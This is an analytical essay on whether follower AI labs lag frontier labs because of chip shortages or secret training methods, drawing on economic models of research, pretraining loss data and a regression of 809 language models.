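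Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had made a faulty measurement and had nothing to check it against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner blames that choice for the failure of the German project. Secrecy hurt the Germans so much because they had made a mistake and never saw an American reactor that would have exposed it. Follower AI labs, however, do see the leaders' finished products, which was the basis for Yao Shunyu's confidence in Chinese teams.

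*Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, examines how well secrets last in other industries, using 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. In roughly one case in seven, though, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, usually because the innovator's long experience in the field had given it know-how that its patents did not reveal.

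Mansfield later asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about their new technology. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year of its development. Processes took somewhat longer to leak than products.

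These figures suggest a smaller handicap than Aschenbrenner claims. At his rate of progress, a lab that stays one year behind on methods needs about 3.2 times the leader's compute. That is a serious disadvantage, close to the fourfold gap Liang estimated for Chinese labs in 2024 and about equal to the threefold cost Aschenbrenner attributes to chip controls. Secrets would have to last two years to be worth a factor of 10 in compute, and four years to be worth a factor of 100.

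Copying may be easier in AI than in those industries in some ways and harder in others. An imitator can rent or buy chips that also serve its other projects instead of building a factory, and researchers often move between labs. But training methods are processes, which a lab uses inside its own data centres and never has to sell. Knowing a method may also not be enough to use it. A lab that has heard how a rival trains its models but has never kept tens of thousands of chips running together resembles Mansfield's expensive cases.

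### The forecast against the record

Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions can now be checked, two and a half years later. He expected labs to get past the limits of ordinary text data with reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, depend heavily on reinforcement learning. He also expected a rival without the new methods to be stuck. OpenAI did not publish its method, but followers reproduced reasoning models within months.

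The frontier labs have also stayed fairly close to one another. In a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the labs' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and the company then caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, a well-funded and very capable rival took about a year to match OpenAI's gain, which is close to Mansfield's figures. But Anthropic may have started late because it had other priorities.

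The gap between countries is harder to judge. In May 2026, Liang reported a lag of 12 to 18 months. That is large enough to matter, but some of it comes from having far fewer chips, so secrecy must account for less than the full lag. Chinese lab leaders have not reported anything like a tenfold disadvantage in methods, though they might have one without knowing it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for open models has been his least accurate. He expected closed frontier models to leave them far behind, but the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail by months. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain part of this. Aschenbrenner said labs had to protect their methods and their model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Distillation requires neither, so followers could get much of the benefit even if the frontier labs kept all their methods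 secret.

Aschenbrenner predicted the divergence only if secrets stayed secret, and he expected them to leak. Closely matched labs are therefore consistent with his theory if the followers stole or overheard what they needed. They are equally consistent with methods that were never that valuable or that competent teams could easily rediscover. Telling these explanations apart would require tracing how particular methods reached particular labs. But both count against the claim that secrecy, as labs have practised it since 2024, sets followers back several years.

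### The 2026 jump in OpenAI's pretraining

The newest evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

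*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

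OpenAI has become much better at pretraining and has not said how. This supports Aschenbrenner's prediction less than it first seems to, because the ratio is high partly due to slow progress before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

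The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed whatever had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, applied two years of ordinary improvements in method, and then ran larger and larger training jobs on compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw's explanation is right, both chips and unpublished methods contributed.

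A rough calculation shows why the loss figures alone are not enough to divide the credit. Under the usual scaling laws, the fall in loss over a short range is proportional to the number of tenfold increases in effective compute, so a fall 7.1 times as fast requires 7.1 times as many tenfold increases per year. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been tripling each year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, which is not plausible. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year, or nearly ninefold in the nine months from February to November.

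Chips could supply a ninefold increase. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, as its spending has recently, then after two years without a larger training run it could do one nine times as big. Better methods could also supply it, since two years of progress at Aschenbrenner's rate amount to a factor of 10. Figures for each model's training compute would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI keeps them secret.

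Even the share due to methods may not help followers much. If OpenAI mainly learned how to keep very large training runs from failing, that knowledge would not help a lab like DeepSeek, which cannot afford such runs.

Anthropic's figures give the secrecy argument more support. Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two labs test on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic may have known how to keep improving its pretraining while OpenAI, with plenty of chips, did not. In that case, knowledge that Anthropic kept to itself would have held back even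 a frontier lab for a year or two. OpenAI may also have chosen to neglect pretraining because reinforcement learning was then a cheaper way to improve its models.

This does not show that OpenAI's models are now improving seven times as fast. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the same point. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning: GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The measurements may also be inaccurate. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how newer models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

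Frontier labs may also be using their own AI systems to find better methods faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. The same data also fit nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late.

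Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. Secret methods would then become more valuable, even if labs guarded them no better than they do now. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of roughly threefold, a follower one year behind on methods would need ten times the leader's compute to keep up.

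## Models of how chips and knowledge combine in AI research

The arguments so far mostly treat chips and know-how as separate, although labs need chips for the experiments that produce much of their know-how. Whether the two shortages are separate depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists have recently built models of how chips and researchers combine in AI research. Most wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a runaway acceleration, but the models also apply to follower labs.

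### Research as production

Economists treat research as a kind of production, in which people and equipment go in and better methods come out. For an AI lab, the equipment is the compute it uses for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the improvement in a lab's methods as

ΔA = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of the lab's methods, as in E = A × C, and ΔA is the rate at which A rises. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last if φ is below 1, and easier if φ is above 1. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work when many people do research at once.

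The lab produces R from research compute, K, and researchers, L:

R = [s × K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − s) × L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

The parameter s, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The more important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace compute. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will use σ percent more compute per researcher.

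If σ is high, a lab can make up for a shortage of chips with enough good people. They can think harder about which experiments to run, or learn from small ones, as Alibaba's Qwen team did. When σ is near zero, research needs a fixed amount of compute per researcher, so extra people have no chips to run their ideas on.

Suppose a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute, and s is one half. If σ is 2.58, the follower achieves 46% of the leader's research effort and could match the leader by employing two and a half times as many researchers. If σ is 1, it achieves 32% and would need ten times as many researchers as the leader. If σ is close to zero, it achieves 10%, and hiring more researchers would not help.

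### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four labs: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each lab and year, they estimated headcount, pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the labs used much more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, this implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean that people and compute substitute for each other easily.

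But frontier models also grew much larger over that decade, and a lab may have to test its ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which measures the input to research as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. They define this as research compute divided by the compute of a full training run, multiplied by a factor x for how well small experiments predict large ones. If results from runs a thousandth of the size are reliable, x is 1,000. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make people and experiments strong complements.

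The data give some reason to doubt the first version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero, but it should not have changed the estimate if raw compute were the right input. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, which would make people and compute mild complements.

The second version has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption gives every lab the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, apart from x. The regression then shows how headcount moved with pay and the size of training runs, but contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate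 badly wrong.

The one-third ratio looks doubtful, since Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the first estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

The headcount figures include sales and office staff, and the model treats all researchers as alike. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that treating researchers as alike implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A follower that lacks a few researchers like Radford may not be able to make up for them with a larger staff, whatever the value of σ.

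*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. Only two years of the data come from DeepSeek, so the estimates mostly describe frontier labs.

Even if the second version is right, what it means for a follower depends on what the follower wants to build. A lab that has a tenth of the leader's chips and trains models with a tenth of the compute can run as many experiments sized for its own models as the leader can for its larger ones. Having fewer chips hurts the lab's research if it wants to match the leader's largest models, or if the most valuable methods help only at large scale.

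### A follower that learns from the leader

Whitfill and Wu's labs improve only through their own research, but real followers also learn from the leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes both routes. The paper is about whether rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, which depends on how fast a follower would catch up with a leader that had stopped. With the symbols slightly simplified, the follower's progress per month is

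dF<sub>B</sub>/dt = a × e<sup>gt</sup> × p + δ × (F − F<sub>B</sub>)

F is the leader's capability, F<sub>B</sub> is the follower's, and t is time in months. On Gan's scale, 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a at capability 0. The follower's research capacity grows at rate g as it gets more chips, and p is the boost its own AI gives to its research, which rises from 1 to 10 across the scale. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and drops to zero if the follower catches up.

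Better secrecy lowers δ, and scarcer chips lower a or g. To compare these effects, we can hold the follower's own research steady, so that the first term is just a, and assume the leader advances at a constant speed v. The gap then changes each month by v − a − δ × gap and settles at (v − a) ÷ δ, where that change is zero. If v is 1, the gap is the follower's lag in months.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Lag if δ is 10% a month | Lag if δ is 5% a month |
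|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 12 months |

Halving diffusion always doubles the lag, but the effect of halving a follower's own research speed depends on how fast it was. For a follower that starts at 0.8 of the leader's speed, it triples the lag from two months to six, so losing research speed lengthens the lag more than secrecy that halves diffusion. For a follower that starts at 0.4, halving research speed to 0.2 would raise the lag only from six months to eight, so secrecy lengthens it more. The two losses are equally bad for a follower at two thirds of the leader's speed.

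The effects also appear at different speeds. The gap moves halfway to its new level in about seven months when δ is 10% and about 14 months when it is 5%. At 5%, a lab that tightened its security would therefore wait more than a year for half the benefit.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a lab would have to lose three quarters of its chips before its research slowed to half the pace. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at 0.32 of the leader's speed. Halving its chips would lengthen its lag by about 13%, while halving diffusion would still double it. On these assumptions, secrecy hurts the labs with the fewest chips most.

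Gan's own calculations concern a leader that stops completely, and in that case diffusion and the follower's own research are closer to equal in importance. In the main scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Halving diffusion raises that to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Relative to the size of the cut, slower research delays the follower slightly more, because a follower approaching a stationary leader has less and less to copy and must make the remaining progress itself.

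Nobody has measured δ, so Gan chose the value that fits a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower trails by six months and needs 12 to catch up. At that value, 10.6% a month, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. In a simpler version of the calculation, the share rises to 94% if the assumed lead is four months and falls to 58% if it is eight. The follower's own research in the scenario runs at only 0.13 of the leader's pace, which under the square-root rule corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's compute.

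δ cannot be inferred from a follower's lag either. A 12-month lag fits a follower that does research at 80% of the leader's speed and picks up less than 2% of the gap each month. It also fits one that does research at 10% of the leader's speed and picks up 7.5%, equally well. The first would gain most from chips and the second from know-how, but an outsider could not tell them apart by comparing only the dates of their models.

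The equation probably overstates the effect of knowledge, because its second term turns the leader's know-how into capability without using the follower's chips, whereas in practice copying also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower that instantly understood a new model would still need a training run of perhaps three months to use that knowledge, while the leader kept advancing. A shortage of chips would then lower δ as well as a. The equation also assumes that knowledge flows only from leader to follower, although frontier labs read the papers that followers such as DeepSeek publish.

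### Reaching old capabilities and new ones

In Gan's equation, a follower that learned everything instantly would have no lag, but under E = A × C it would still have less effective compute than the leader because it would use the same methods on fewer chips. This is the basis of Anthropic's claim that better methods multiply compute and do not replace it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) work out the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

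"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more labs can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which also helps the labs with the largest budgets.

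Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a particular new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor's models are much more capable.

A rough calculation shows how large a lag a shortage of chips alone can produce. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both know the same methods, which become three times as efficient each year. If neither lab adds chips, the follower reaches the leader's present level after about 25 months. If both also triple their chips each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the lag is about 12 and a half months. Even without secret methods, then, a leader with more chips could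 have a lead close to the low end of the 12 to 18 months that Liang reported for DeepSeek's lag in May 2026.

The tenfold gap is realistic for some followers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

In their simplest case, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that every lab gets improvements at the same time and that labs have only the models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. Unpublished methods reach other labs mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and parallel discovery. Secrecy weakens the access effect, because followers can reproduce an old capability cheaply only once they learn or rediscover the cheaper method. Followers can avoid both obstacles when a leader sells access to its model or releases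 the weights. The paper illustrates these effects with diagrams and examples but does not estimate their size for actual labs.

The leader's advantage can also disappear if performance has an upper limit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has hardly mattered for that task since. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It compares a developer whose compute budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from the same improvements in methods and hardware. The gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100%, but on many measures without one, such as the length of task an AI can complete, it never closes.

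In their idealised formula, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have a model that makes about 1.4 times as many errors. If the leader's model is wrong 1% of the time, the two models score 99% and 98.6% on a test, which is almost the same. But if they made errors at those rates on each step of a job that needs 100 correct steps in a row, the leader's model would succeed 37% of the time and the follower's 24%. A follower that seems to have caught up on a benchmark may therefore still lack the chips for harder work.

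### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, the L in the research formula stood for people, and a lab with few chips could still hire them. AI systems that do research run on chips, so compute now supplies part of L as well as K. Whitfill and Wu write a lab's research labour as

L = H + (A × K<sub>inf</sub>) ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, K<sub>inf</sub> is the compute the lab uses to run AI researchers, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs when A is 1. These definitions assume that an AI can fully replace a human researcher.

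The follower in the earlier example has the leader's staff but a tenth of its chips. If each lab employs 1,000 human researchers and the leader can also run 9,000 AI researchers, the follower can run 900, provided its methods are as good. Their research labour was equal before, but now the leader has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and the follower 1,900. With a σ of 2.58, the follower's research effort falls from 46% of the leader's to 17%. A high elasticity let the follower make up for missing chips with people, but that helps much less when most of the researchers also need chips.

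When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is near zero, the follower's effort stays at 10% of the leader's. A lack of experiments was already holding the follower back, and the leader has no spare chips for its extra researchers to run experiments on.

Worse methods also reduce the number of AI researchers a lab can run per chip, since A appears in the formula, so a follower that falls behind on methods falls further behind. An outsider would correctly see that such a lab lacks know-how, but the cause would be its shortage of chips. Giving it the leader's current methods would help only until the leader's larger research force found better ones.

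Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, and there are signs that it has begun to happen. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 post in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public figures on how large that share is at any lab. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that frontier labs' gains from using their own AI in research were perhaps noticeable and would probably become much larger within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

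Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%, but self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 15% per point. They consider the estimate very uncertain and think the effect is getting stronger. A follower can fall further behind well before that threshold if the leader gains more from its AI researchers than the follower does.

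Tadepalli's model shows why know-how would be of limited help to a follower in this position. It divides AI research into many tasks, all of which matter. Progress can let AI do more of these tasks or do more work per unit of compute. But a lab can never do more research than its human researchers and the AI researchers its chips can run would do together. A follower that learned to automate every task but got no more chips would have to spread the same few AI researchers over more tasks. A method that halved the compute needed to run each AI researcher would help it more. In the example above, that method would give the follower 900 extra AI researchers and the leader 9,000.

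Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not those that labs need for experiments and training, so it may understate how much a follower depends on hardware. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency is a bigger obstacle to self-sustaining progress than the range of tasks AI can do, but published estimates disagree more about the rate of efficiency gains than about any other input.

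AI researchers could also help followers in ways these models leave out. A follower could rent a frontier lab's AI to do research, and so use the leader's chips as well, although the frontier lab might keep its best models to itself. AI researchers might learn more from small experiments than people can. This would raise x, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant, and reduce the need for chips. AI researchers might also make it easy to rebuild a rival's method from a few hints, which in Gan's terms would raise δ and make secrets less valuable. Nobody has tested how large these effects would be.

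None of the models combines measured research inputs with measured diffusion. Whitfill and Wu use data on labs but assume that labs learn nothing from one another, and in Gan's model the follower learns from the leader at a rate taken from a scenario. To build a better model, economists would need to know how much compute each lab gives to experiments and to AI researchers, and how those amounts have changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could also randomly vary how much staff and compute its teams get. Because that would be expensive, they propose instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

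## Statistical studies: what explains performance and what innovations cost

Researchers can use data on past AI systems to estimate some of the quantities in the models of AI research that nobody has measured directly. Mertens and colleagues compared hundreds of AI models to see whether some developers get more out of their compute than others, which is close to asking how much withheld knowledge helps. Others have measured how much compute particular inventions save and how much it took to discover them.

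### A regression on 809 models

The data cover 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, Mertens and colleagues recorded the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute with a standard rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. They then fitted this equation:

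ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β × log<sub>10</sub>(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, a scale that accounts for how hard it is to gain the last few points before 100%. The term δ is a bonus shared by all models from the same period, ν is one shared by all models from the same developer, and ε is what remains for the individual model. Mertens and colleagues measured δ relative to models released in the year to September 2023 and ν relative to a group of small developers.

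The estimate for β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The other terms can also be converted into compute, so a developer bonus of ν has a compute multiplier of 10<sup>ν ÷ 0.789</sup>. Each multiplier is therefore an estimate of part of A in E = A × C.

Because of shared progress, a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match what the same kind of developer achieved in the third and last period, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of these two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude. But the whole gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 122 models from major developers, they estimated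 shared progress at a factor of about 2.2, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no progress.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers' models. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample. Another 32% to 47% is variation among models from the same developer and period. Among a major developer's models, one at the 90th percentile turns compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. This spread suggests that know-how isn't simply something a lab has or lacks. Some of the spread, however, comes from differences in purpose, since a lab may build a model for programming and not care how it does on a general test.

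### Comparing the frontier labs with DeepSeek

The developer multipliers range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia, all relative to small developers. Microsoft's high multiplier doesn't mean that it had the best secret methods, because its Phi models are small and learned largely from text that stronger models had written. Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues credit the gains from such help to the developer and leave the teacher model's compute out of c.

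Training on a teacher model's outputs can greatly reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the compute. A follower that trains on a frontier lab's outputs would look efficient in this regression, even if it never learned how the lab built its model.

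The comparison between DeepSeek and the frontier labs matters most for the question of chips or know-how. The coefficients in the paper's appendix give multipliers of about 6.2 for Google, 8.7 for Anthropic and 10.5 for OpenAI. Each lab's advantage over DeepSeek is its multiplier divided by DeepSeek's 2.3. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on narrower groups of models, and the advantage varies a good deal among them.

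| Efficiency relative to DeepSeek | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The larger half of those 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in the first column are close to the fourfold gap that Liang guessed in 2024. At the two rates of progress that Amodei gives, a factor of 4.6 amounts to between one and three years of improvement in methods. The second column suggests a much smaller gap, and in the third, DeepSeek is level with Google.

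The Chinese labs also differ from one another as much as they differ from the frontier labs. Across all models, Alibaba and 01.AI both rank ahead of Google. 01.AI, a start-up that was never at the frontier, has a multiplier of about 23, more than twice OpenAI's. The multiplier probably reflects more than know-how, since 01.AI is unlikely to have had better know-how than OpenAI. It could also reflect a preference for small models or for training data that resembles the test.

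The estimates for the closed labs are very imprecise. OpenAI's multiplier ranges from about 1.4 to about 79 within one standard error of the estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models or the amount of text used to train them, so Mertens and colleagues used outside guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models.

At least one of the guesses is too high. The paper puts the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 10<sup>27.6</sup> operations, or about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, about a third of the paper's figure. Chips in real training runs reach perhaps 40%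 of their rated speed, which would put GPT-4.5 between 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Another Epoch AI estimate is lower, at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but it apparently comes from the model's benchmark scores, so it isn't an independent check.

The paper's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also seems too high, for a different reason. The figure is 10<sup>25.8</sup> operations, which is what the six-operations rule gives for the model's full 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an eighteenth as much. The lower figure is consistent with V3's absence from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

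If a lab's compute is overstated, the regression understates its efficiency. An average overstatement of 4.6-fold across DeepSeek's models would erase OpenAI's lead in efficiency. But OpenAI's compute may be overstated by as much or more, which would restore or enlarge its lead. The regression shows that efficiency differs a great deal between developers, but it cannot establish whether the frontier labs had better methods than DeepSeek.

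### Growth over time and gaps on a single date

The paper's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best-scoring model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress would have added 0.7, and OpenAI's generally higher efficiency than Meta's would have added 0.3. GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was less efficient than is typical for OpenAI.

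That inefficiency may come largely from the inflated compute figure. With the range calculated from Epoch AI's chip estimates and the same β, growth in compute would have added 1.7 to 2.3, or roughly 70% to 90% of the actual gain. The headline finding is therefore still reasonably well supported after this correction.

In a robustness check, Mertens and colleagues dropped the models with guessed compute, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%. They again found that compute was the main driver, but here the finding does not hold after the same correction. If V3 used 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it had only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and the extra compute would explain about a quarter of its improvement. Better methods and data, possibly with some help from other models, would have to explain the rest. This is a rough calculation,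 because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change β. Still, DeepSeek, which was short of chips, made most of this advance by other means.

The original headline describes growth over time, so even that result would not show that followers trail mainly because they lack chips. According to the paper, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in under two years, and almost any other influence looks small beside that. The difference in compute between two labs on the same date is far smaller. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and uses it 4.6 times as efficiently, chips account for 60% of the gap between them on a logarithmic scale and know-how for 40%. If the leader has only three times the compute, know-how accounts for more than half.

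Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without access to rapidly growing compute is likely to fall behind at the frontier. The inference is sound for a lab whose compute stays flat while the leaders' grows 5,000-fold. It is less informative about a lab whose compute grows nearly as fast as the leaders', because that lab's lag would depend heavily on its methods.

The paper finds that methods matter more below the frontier. From 2023 on, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when the data include small developers. Shared progress and developer-specific technique contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Knowing how to build a small model well is therefore very valuable to a follower that wants to sell a cheap model of middling ability.

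The regression may also attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods. Each developer has a single efficiency term for the whole two and a half years, so a method that OpenAI discovered in 2024 does not count as part of its advantage. OpenAI's newer models generally had both more compute and newer methods, and the regression tends to attribute the joint improvement to compute. Epoch AI describes a related problem in its own estimates of progress, which assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

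The data also end just before the relation between compute and performance changed at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they could not count the compute such models use while answering. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. New post-training methods had made it possible to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In an illustration with round numbers, a lab that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

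For a while, know-how did more than scale to advance the frontier. Epoch AI did not expect this to last, because labs were raising post-training spending so quickly that it would soon make up much of the cost of a training run. Amodei had predicted the same about his "crossover point" at the start of the year.

### Methods that are worth more at scale

A regression on finished models can show that one lab is more efficient than another, but not which methods make it so. Epoch AI had earlier found that better methods cut the compute needed to train language models about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that reduction to particular inventions.

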